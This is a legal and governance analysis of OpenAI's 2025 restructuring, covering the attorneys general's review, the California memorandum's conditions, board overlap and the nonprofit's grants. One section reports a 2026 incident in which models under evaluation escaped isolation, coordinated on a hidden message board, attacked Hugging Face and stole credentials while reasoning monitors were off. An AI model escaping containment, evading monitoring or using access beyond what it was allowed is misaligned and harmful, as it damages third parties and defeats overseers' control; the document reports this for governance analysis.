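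OpenAI has two reasonable replies. The first is that the nonprofit has weaker control now than it had over the capped-profit company, so investors' acceptance of the new version doesn't prove that they would have accepted the old one. This could help to justify the October 2025 deal, but not the December plan, which would have removed control altogether. The second is that OpenAI might have raised even more, or sold its shares at a higher price, with no nonprofit above it. That is probably true, but a charity can't drop a safeguard just because investors would pay more without it.

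The later fundraising is much less informative about the profit cap, because all of it came after OpenAI had agreed to remove it. OpenAI raised more than $20 billion under the old structure, and SoftBank would have invested another $20 billion even if the caps had stayed, so OpenAI could still raise capital with the caps in place. But the $122 billion round was three times the size of the SoftBank deal, and nobody knows how much of that money investors would have provided with their returns capped. They might have accepted a higher cap, or one that rose every year like Microsoft's. OpenAI's lawyers don't mention whether it ever offered them either.

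## What the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed and decided

OpenAI negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and in October 2025 each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the recapitalization. Because the restructuring was negotiated, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's need for capital met the test for deviation or cy-près.

### From the first letter to the reversal of May 2025

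Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers that month, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), she asked to review the terms of any conversion "prior to its consummation". She also wrote that charitable assets should not go to private interests "without due consideration". Lawyers often use "consideration" to mean payment, so she may have been asking for a fair price, careful thought, or both. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, answered that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". The passages Axios quotes from her letter don't mention safety or control, which later became Delaware's first two concerns.

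Jennings also disclosed her investigation in a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). At the time, the judge was about to rule on Musk's request to block the conversion.

California may have started earlier. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation, which would put its start in the spring of 2024. Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that Bonta's office refused Musk's request to join the suit in April 2025. The office wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

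Bonta's office was discussing the December plan directly with OpenAI, so his refusal didn't mean he accepted it. In its letter to him that May, OpenAI (2025) referred to facts it had already "discussed in detail with your office". Its lawyers chose not to answer every legal argument in the April petition.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company to support Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks. Lawyers for the two states argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring.

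The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. The talks were private, so outsiders can't tell how close either state came to suing.

### What the talks added between May and October

After the May plan, Not For Private Gain listed as unknown whether the PBC would need a majority of independent directors, and whether it would keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. OpenAI had also not agreed to put the mission first on any subject. The October agreement addressed all three points at least partly, so the attorneys general seem to have won a lot after the public argument about control had died down.

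In September 2025, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers, the attorneys general also wrote to the company that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. Both offices evidently interpreted the certificate's words "benefits all of humanity" as including safety.

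OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI dated 27 October, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection on 28 October, the day the deal closed.

### Delaware's three concerns

Jennings's office describes three concerns that guided its review:

- OpenAI's "public safety mission" should come first, and the PBC's financial interests should not dilute it.
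- The nonprofit should keep control of the PBC.
- The deal should treat the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

The phrase "public safety mission" is narrower than the mission in OpenAI's certificate, under which AGI must benefit all of humanity. Delaware's emphasis on safety may explain why the October deal puts the mission first in decisions about safety and security, while decisions about who benefits are subject to the ordinary balancing of interests.

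Delaware relied on Moelis for financial advice. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's letters, discussed the deal a week after it closed on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*. He read Delaware's statement to mean that Jennings would accept the deal only if her own financial advisers considered it fair to the nonprofit. He found this reassuring and thought OpenAI would struggle to get an "embarrassingly small" warrant past them, but he doubted that the warrant was large enough to make up for the lost profit caps.

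Moelis's involvement is the best evidence that the nonprofit got a defensible price, because Moelis was working for the state, not OpenAI. But Delaware's announcement does not include a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up or the probability of enormous profits that Moelis assumed.

### The conditions in California's memorandum

The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed has 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's conditions are very similar, and Not For Private Gain matches most of them, paragraph by paragraph, to California's. The main conditions follow.

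| Condition | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | The company can't adopt a more convenient public benefit | No express promise that the nonprofit will never amend its own mission |
| The nonprofit holds the Class N stock | Its choice of the PBC's directors, and its veto over some major changes | The nonprofit's board may give up the stock |
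| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Decisions about dangerous models are kept separate from stockholders' profits | No definition of safety and security |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | A check from outside the PBC, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release | Not all of the documents defining its powers are public |
| The nonprofit gets free access to technology and staff | Its ability to do its own work on the mission | Only what it reasonably needs |
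| California gets 21 days' notice of certain changes | Time for the attorney general to go to court | No veto |

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's current mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". Those words fix the mission on the day of the deal but don't clearly bind the nonprofit afterwards. The list of changes that require notice to California includes a change to the PBC's mission but not to the nonprofit's own. This omission is odd because, under charity law, a nonprofit's purpose is found in its certificate. It may matter little in practice, since the two missions must be identical and OpenAI could hardly amend one without the other.

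The nonprofit's power to appoint directors and its veto over major changes both depend on its Class N stock, which its board may give up. If the board did so, the PBC's certificate would still contain the rule that puts the mission first on safety, but the nonprofit could no longer veto changes to that rule.

The board isn't entirely free to give up the stock. Its directors must act to further the mission, and an attorney general could sue them for breaching that duty. Giving up the stock would probably also count as a change of control, which requires notice. But under the memorandum the state would have to go to court to stop the nonprofit, whereas a charity that needs deviation has to go to court itself and prove its case.

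The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the PBC. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information that PBC directors regularly get. Without this access, the chair might know less about the company than the committee's other members, who can be PBC directors.

The committee's powers come from a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024, and from a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta but did not have to publish it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the resolution because the memorandum quotes only part of it.

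**The 21 days' notice.** Suppose a large technology company offers to buy the PBC and the nonprofit's board wants to accept. The process would go as follows:

1. The nonprofit writes to California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to the sale.
2. The letter must include all the material facts. If it leaves some out, it doesn't count as notice.
3. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the sale and charge their reasonable costs to the nonprofit.
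4. If the attorney general objects and the nonprofit won't back down, the state has to ask a court to stop the sale.
5. If the state does nothing, the board can consent once the 21 days are over.

The same procedure applies if the nonprofit wants to approve a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Three weeks is a short time to assess the sale of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the attorney general should already know something about the company. Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the PBC's senior staff four times a year. Whitmer describes these meetings as a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more.

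Other conditions go beyond what Delaware law requires of a PBC. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year. Directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the PBC's boards need annual training in their separate duties. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have a second director who doesn't serve on the PBC's board.

The memorandum doesn't mention the profit caps, the nonprofit's old right to govern AGI, or what the nonprofit should fund. It requires the nonprofit to carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its certificate, so Bonta could still object to grants that had nothing to do with AI. Whitmer thinks the attorneys general didn't intervene significantly on AGI, and he calls the result a "poignant loss".

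### A promise not to object

The Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls the outcome a settlement in its title. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) calls it an agreement. A settlement usually ends a lawsuit, and sometimes a judge has to approve it. Neither attorney general had sued OpenAI over the restructuring, so there was no judge to approve the terms.

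The two states also used different legal forms. Jennings issued her own statement, while Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI. California's agreement is easier to enforce as a contract because disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to California's agreement, but many of its terms concern what the PBC will do, so California may have to enforce them through the nonprofit. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, one of the for-profit companies, signed for the nonprofit. That is probably lawful, but it doesn't suggest that the charity was negotiating independently of its business.

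California's promise not to object to the deal is conditional. Bonta's office made it "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit, and assumed that OpenAI had left out no material facts. The office said it knew of no facts contradicting those representations, which is much weaker than finding that they were true. It also reserved all its rights.

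Those rights have some practical value. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring. California sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the same cyberattack in November 2026. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so the 2025 deal did not stop Bonta from using his other powers.

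Reversing the recapitalization would be far harder. OpenAI has sold shares to many new investors since October 2025, and a judge would hesitate to take those shares away over something OpenAI had failed to tell a regulator. If OpenAI breaks a condition, a court is more likely to order it to comply.

The attorneys general could not make the recapitalization lawful just by not opposing it. In *Alco Gravure*, New York's highest court let employees challenge a foundation's plan even though the attorney general had not objected. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, similarly said after the deal closed that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right that their agreement didn't bind Musk, whose case went to trial the next year. "Hastily"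 is unfair to a review that had lasted more than a year in Delaware, although California signed only two weeks after OpenAI finished giving formal notice.

### What standard the offices seem to have applied

California's memorandum and Delaware's announcement mention neither equitable deviation nor cy-près. Not For Private Gain's detailed analysis of Delaware's Statement of No Objection reports no finding under either doctrine. What the offices asked for and what they left out are therefore the best evidence of the standard they applied.

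| Question | Deviation | Cy-près | California's memorandum and Delaware's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the old purpose failed? | Need not be shown | Must be shown | Not discussed, and the purpose stays the same |
| Do unforeseen circumstances hinder the purpose? | Usually must be shown | Not a separate requirement | Not discussed |
| How must the change relate to the purpose? | It must further the same purpose | The new purpose must be close to the old one | The mission must stay the same, with continuing control and safeguards |
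| Did the charity get a fair price? | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Required |

The offices almost certainly did not apply cy-près. They insisted that the nonprofit keep its mission, which would have made no sense if they had found that the mission had failed. They appear to have treated the October deal as a change in the means of pursuing that mission, or at least to have wanted it to be one.

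The attorneys general don't seem to have applied the full test for deviation either. OpenAI's main argument was that it couldn't raise enough money under the old terms, but neither document contains a finding on whether that was true or an explanation of why the mission would be better off without the caps. Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission". If that is correct, a court applying deviation should have refused the restructuring, whatever price the nonprofit received.

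The offices' approach looks most like a review of whether a nonprofit corporation's directors had done their duty. California's memorandum describes those duties as loyalty and care under Delaware law, and requires directors to act in support of the mission. The nonprofit has to keep enough power to pursue its purpose and get fair value for what it gives up, but it doesn't have to prove that the restructuring was necessary. The approach fits the corporate-law position better than the trust doctrines, even though California courts often treat a charity's assets as if they were in trust.

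Bonta's public statement is closer to trust law. He said his office had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose", which is the principle behind *Queen of Angels*. He may have meant this as a legal standard or only as a general description of his job. Both offices wanted the nonprofit to keep control and could agree on that without deciding which body of law required it, so they may have left the question open on purpose.

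Their resistance to the December plan is equally ambiguous. They may have thought that the plan changed OpenAI's purpose and needed a ground for cy-près, that the directors were breaching their duties, or that the nonprofit was getting too little for giving up control. Any one of these concerns would have been enough reason to object.

Part of California's agreement has little to do with charity law. Its opening paragraphs mention the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in the state and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. The first numbered term keeps both headquarters in California, which helps Bonta supervise the nonprofit because his authority depends on its operating or holding assets there. But the number of jobs is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's purpose had changed, so a judge would have had no reason to mention it.

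### Whether a court should have decided

The attorneys general could have gone to court. Public Citizen pointed out that Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers, and that California law gives Bonta broad power to investigate whether a charity is following its articles. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

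Jennings and Bonta would have run a serious risk of losing in court. Delaware's courts might have followed *Oberly* and held that a nonprofit corporation has the flexibility of corporate law. OpenAI could then have returned to something like the December plan from a much stronger position. By negotiating, Jennings and Bonta avoided that risk and kept the nonprofit in control.

They also got terms that a court might not have ordered. A judge deciding on deviation can attach conditions, as Judge Ott did when he required the Barnes Foundation to reproduce its old galleries, but it would be unusual for a judge to impose quarterly meetings with a company's executives. An official in Jennings's office called the PBC's adoption of the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Because California published its memorandum, outsiders can check the terms one by one, as critics did a year later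 in *OpenAI Report Card*.

Negotiation is not clearly faster than going to court. Delaware's review of OpenAI took more than a year. The Barnes Foundation waited about two years for a court's permission to move, but the Corcoran hearing lasted only six days.

The main drawback of negotiating in private was that outsiders could not test the evidence. Some of the most important facts about the old structure came out later, through Musk's lawsuit, including the size of the total profit cap and how much intellectual property the nonprofit had transferred in 2019. Both offices may have already known these facts, but the petitioners and the public, whose interests the offices were representing, had to argue about the nonprofit's price without them.

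A hearing would also have let the critics get answers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A judge could have asked OpenAI for examples of the nonprofit doing so. Opponents of the Corcoran's plan had been able to call witnesses, while the people who petitioned Bonta could send him letters but could not question OpenAI's bankers about whether investors would have accepted a higher cap.

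A court ruling would also have benefited other charities, because it would have helped to settle whether cy-près binds a nonprofit corporation in Delaware, or how a court should classify control over a subsidiary. Without one, the next charity that wants to restructure a valuable company has only OpenAI's terms to copy, and no legal reasoning from which to work out which terms it needs.

In October 2025, OpenAI and the attorneys general could have asked a judge to approve the terms they had negotiated. The Corcoran's trustees had likewise worked out a detailed plan before they went to court, and the judge still made them prove their case. Seeking court approval would have kept most of what the states had won, produced public findings on the need for capital and the price of the caps, and given OpenAI better protection against later challenges. SoftBank's deadline at the end of December left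 only two months, which is tight, but the parties had known about it since March.

OpenAI had a good reason not to go to court, since asking for permission would have conceded that it might need it. The attorneys general had less reason to go without a hearing. They had already secured the nonprofit's control through negotiation, and they could have made a hearing one of their conditions. They were probably right to negotiate first, given the risk of losing in court over the December plan, but they should then have taken the agreed deal to a judge.

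## Whether the nonprofit's control has worked since October 2025

The best argument that the October 2025 deal changed only OpenAI's means is that the nonprofit kept enough power over the company to continue pursuing its purpose. This argument assumes that the nonprofit can and does use that power. Suppose the Mill Street trustees moved their clinic into a company and kept the right to appoint its directors. If they then appointed themselves, hired nobody to check how the company treated uninsured patients, and spent their time awarding scholarships, the trust would in practice have become a scholarship fund, even though its deed still described a clinic.

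OpenAI's record since the recapitalization could matter if the nonprofit has settled into a different kind of work, because a court that followed *Queen of Angels* would look at how the nonprofit has operated and described itself. Neglect alone doesn't change a charity's purpose, however. Trustees who neglect a charity's clinic, for example, breach their duty, and an attorney general can sue them because the old purpose still binds them. A court would also judge the recapitalization mainly by what people knew in October 2025.

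### The committee's use of its powers

Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in an audit of OpenAI's first year under the new structure, and accepts the testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the condition that lets the committee halt a release.

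Testimony under oath is some evidence, and so is a critic's acceptance, but outsiders still don't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the recapitalization. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for short delays that caused little disruption.

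In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends meetings of the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In its announcement, the Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

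*OpenAI Report Card*, a publication by campaigners, describes the appointment as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. That may be right about OpenAI's motive, but Christiano is still useful to the committee because he can understand the technical evidence himself and owes no duty to the PBC's stockholders.

The committee's lack of visible staff is a bigger problem. The nonprofit's 2024 tax form lists one employee. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of them help the committee supervise the PBC. The PBC must lend the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, so the committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. But borrowed staff work for the company they are supposed to check, and the part-time directors need someone to tell them when there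 is a reason to ask for a delay.

### Nine directors on both boards

The nonprofit controls the PBC mainly by choosing its directors, and most of the directors it has chosen also sit on the nonprofit's own board. In October 2025, according to OpenAI, all of the nonprofit's eight directors except Kolter also served on the PBC's board. OpenAI said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit within a year. In July 2026, it appointed two directors who serve on both boards. It later met the condition by adding Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone, rather than by moving an existing director. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors (82%) now also sit on the PBC's board, compared with 88% when the deal closed.

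OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who attend both boards do have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing. But the nonprofit's control matters most when the mission and commercial success conflict.

Suppose the committee demanded a six-month delay, the PBC's board ignored it, and Kolter and Christiano asked the nonprofit to replace the PBC's directors. Even if a simple majority of the nonprofit's eleven directors were enough, they would need four more votes, all from people who sit on the board they wanted to replace. This matters less for model releases, because the committee's contract with the PBC gives it an approval right that doesn't depend on such a vote. The nonprofit has no similar committee for prices, partnerships or who gets access to AGI, so it would have to act on those through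 its board.

Critics also question the directors' business interests. Not For Private Gain lists six directors who serve on both boards and have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Interest that critics cite |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
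| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

These ties vary in strength. A bank that buys OpenAI's software would probably lose little if OpenAI delayed a model, but an investor in OpenAI's suppliers could lose a lot if OpenAI stopped growing. *OpenAI Report Card* cites documents from Musk's lawsuit about a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum with California. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held Cerebras shares. The campaigners call this part of a pattern of self-dealing, but owning shares does not prove that a director influenced the contract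 or that OpenAI paid too much. The ties make it less likely that a majority of the board would accept a large loss to the company for the sake of the mission.

OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain concedes that this is correct if "independent" only means not working for the company. The PBC's board decides who is independent, so directors with outside interests help to set the standard for independence.

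### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was training and testing had escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. About 700 AI agents took part. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before the disclosure from reports by OpenAI, outside investigators and the press:

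- **12 May:** Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate on an internal message board.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not yet realized that its own models were responsible.
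- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that they were.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

The PBC's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, such as whether to stop a dangerous test. The incident doesn't show that they broke this rule, because employees seem to have made the decisions, and someone who cared only about the mission could also have underestimated the danger. Models at Anthropic and Meta, neither of which has a nonprofit parent, also broke into outside systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious, partly because OpenAI found the problem early and failed to fix it.

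The incident is more informative about the committee. The committee couldn't have prevented the damage by halting a release, its best-known power, because the models did the damage before OpenAI had released them. But its authority also covers model development, so it could have demanded better isolation or a pause in testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the message board or the crashed server before the attack. Either OpenAI's staff were keeping it too poorly informed to do its job, or it knew and evidently failed to stop the tests in time. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

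OpenAI's written procedures may be part of the problem. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. In September 2026 the framework still didn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release, though OpenAI had said in August that it would update it. OpenAI had also paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could meet a stricter security standard. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but it would be evidence of the nonprofit's control only if the committee had required it, and OpenAI has not said that it did.

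California's attorney general announced an investigation of the incident in September, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. His November lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew and when, but it does not establish that the Foundation or the PBC did anything wrong.

The public record so far would give an attorney general a better case that directors had neglected their duties than that the nonprofit's purpose had changed. Not For Private Gain examined 20 conditions of the 2025 deal and marked none as definitely broken and three as possibly broken: the requirements to consider only the mission on safety, to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. If OpenAI has broken them, the nonprofit could still fix the problem by hiring staff and appointing different directors. It would not have had that power under the December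 2024 plan.

### What the nonprofit's grants show about its purpose

The nonprofit ended 2025 with interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, including rights to further shares, and gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.025% of the value of those interests. Most large American foundations are private foundations, which must pay out 5% of their assets a year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion.

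The comparison is misleading for 2025 because the nonprofit received its shares on 28 October, only nine weeks before the year ended, and could not simply spend them. The $41 million was about three times the cash it had at the start of the year and more than five times the $7.5 million it gave in 2024 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). In March 2026 the nonprofit announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That would be about 0.6% of its interests at the end of 2025, still very little for a grantmaker of its size.

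The ratio of grants to assets can show how active the nonprofit is as a grantmaker, but not whether it is pursuing its purpose, because OpenAI's certificate doesn't require the nonprofit to make grants. The ratio would probably be low if the nonprofit's main charitable work were supervising the company, but it would also be low if the nonprofit neither supervised the company nor made grants. If the nonprofit had given up control in December 2024 and then paid out 5% of its assets a year, it would have looked generous by this measure while doing much less to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

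The subjects of the grants are more useful evidence. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from one round of $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. AI literacy fits the certificate, but mental health support is harder to connect to AGI. The grants were also unrestricted, so recipients didn't have to spend them on anything involving AI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a second round of $50 million for 163 nonprofits that are exploring how AI can help their communities, though they don't have to use any particular tool. These sums are much too small to suggest a new purpose. The argument for a change of purpose would be much stronger if the nonprofit spent billions of dollars a year in the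 same way while the committee still had no staff of its own.

The nonprofit's spending may also benefit the company. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies, whereas OpenAI contributed through its charity. If the charity pays for goodwill that the company would otherwise have bought, the nonprofit is serving the company more than controlling it. Catherine Bracy, whose organization TechEquity has campaigned on the restructuring, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

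Some nonprofits own a business for its profits, which they give away, and others own one so that the business itself serves a social mission. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, calls the first kind of business an income-generating for-profit and the second a socially oriented for-profit. Ikea and Rolex are income-generating. OpenAI was socially oriented before its restructuring, and its nonprofit did not need to give much away because its charitable work was controlling the company.

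Eldar and Ørberg warn that outside investors may push a socially oriented company away from its mission, while the profits of an income-generating company may never reach the people the charity is supposed to help. They wrote before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring took effect, but they add in a note that it appears to move OpenAI toward the income-generating model. They cite the end of limits on investors' profits, the nonprofit's 26% stake and its plans to spend money on health and AI resilience.

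Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supports their reading. When the deal closed, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", but at Musk's trial he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe all of its work. A court that followed *Queen of Angels* would still consider the testimony, because the nonprofit's own chair gave it under oath.

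Kolter's testimony and Christiano's appointment, however, suggest that the nonprofit is interested in more than income, since an owner that wanted only income would have little use for a committee that can delay products. After one year OpenAI looks like a mixture of the two models, which Eldar and Ørberg accept is possible. They give the example of the clothing company Patagonia, where one nonprofit receives the income and a separate trust controls the business. That trust has no share in the profits it might have to sacrifice, but OpenAI's nonprofit does, because it holds valuable ordinary shares as well as the Class N stock.

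OpenAI is also an unusual investment for a charity that wants income. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the income-generating model works because companies like Rolex produce steady profits even when markets fall, whereas OpenAI still depends on money from investors. Some of the nonprofit's critics want it to diversify, mainly in case AI valuations collapse. Selling ordinary shares would also make the nonprofit less dependent on OpenAI's growth when it has to choose between speed and caution.

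A rule that required larger grants could weaken the nonprofit's control. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, which exempts it from the 5% rule. If it became a private foundation, it would have to give away far more, but according to Eldar and Ørberg it would also face a tax of up to 200% if it kept more than 20% of a business for too long. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's stake may have fallen to 22.3% after the company issued new shares, which would still be over the limit.

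### Whether the nonprofit might use its power badly

Most critics worry that the nonprofit will do too little, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that it could also do too much. They worry that self-appointed directors can override investors who have put in billions of dollars. They found only one earlier company with a similar arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

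When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 they announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the Israeli company everything it needed to continue selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

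Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the nonprofit's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The attempt nearly destroyed the company, Altman came back, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found potential competitors. Anthropic also has people who can override investors for its mission, but a large enough majority of its stockholders can dismiss them. OpenAI's stockholders have no such power over the nonprofit's directors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the risk of double trouble remains at OpenAI after the 2025 deal. They predict that few companies will choose such a structure in future. They note that OpenAI has it only because it began as a charity that two states still supervise.

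Nothing like November 2023 has happened since the recapitalization. The committee has asked for delays without a public fight, and investors were willing to put $122 billion into the company in March 2026. This is mild evidence against the warning, but one year without a crisis tells us little about the risk of a rare disaster. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about two decades before the arrangement collapsed.

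The overlap between OpenAI's boards probably makes such a disaster less likely. Nine directors who also have duties to the PBC's stockholders are unlikely to risk destroying the company, and they would know more about its business than a separate board would. But the overlap is also why critics expect these directors to do too little. A more independent board would be more willing to stop a dangerous project, but also more likely to make a damaging mistake. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether society is better off with directors whom OpenAI's investors cannot remove.

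Charity law treats the two risks in Fried and Reiter's warning differently. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the mission, so investors' losses don't count against a decision that serves it. But a board that defeats its own mission has failed the charity, so that risk does matter legally. In November 2023 the nonprofit had full legal control when it fired Sam Altman, and still could not make the decision last. If it ever has to overrule the PBC, it will need the cooperation of employees and investors, as well as the votes to replace the PBC's directors.
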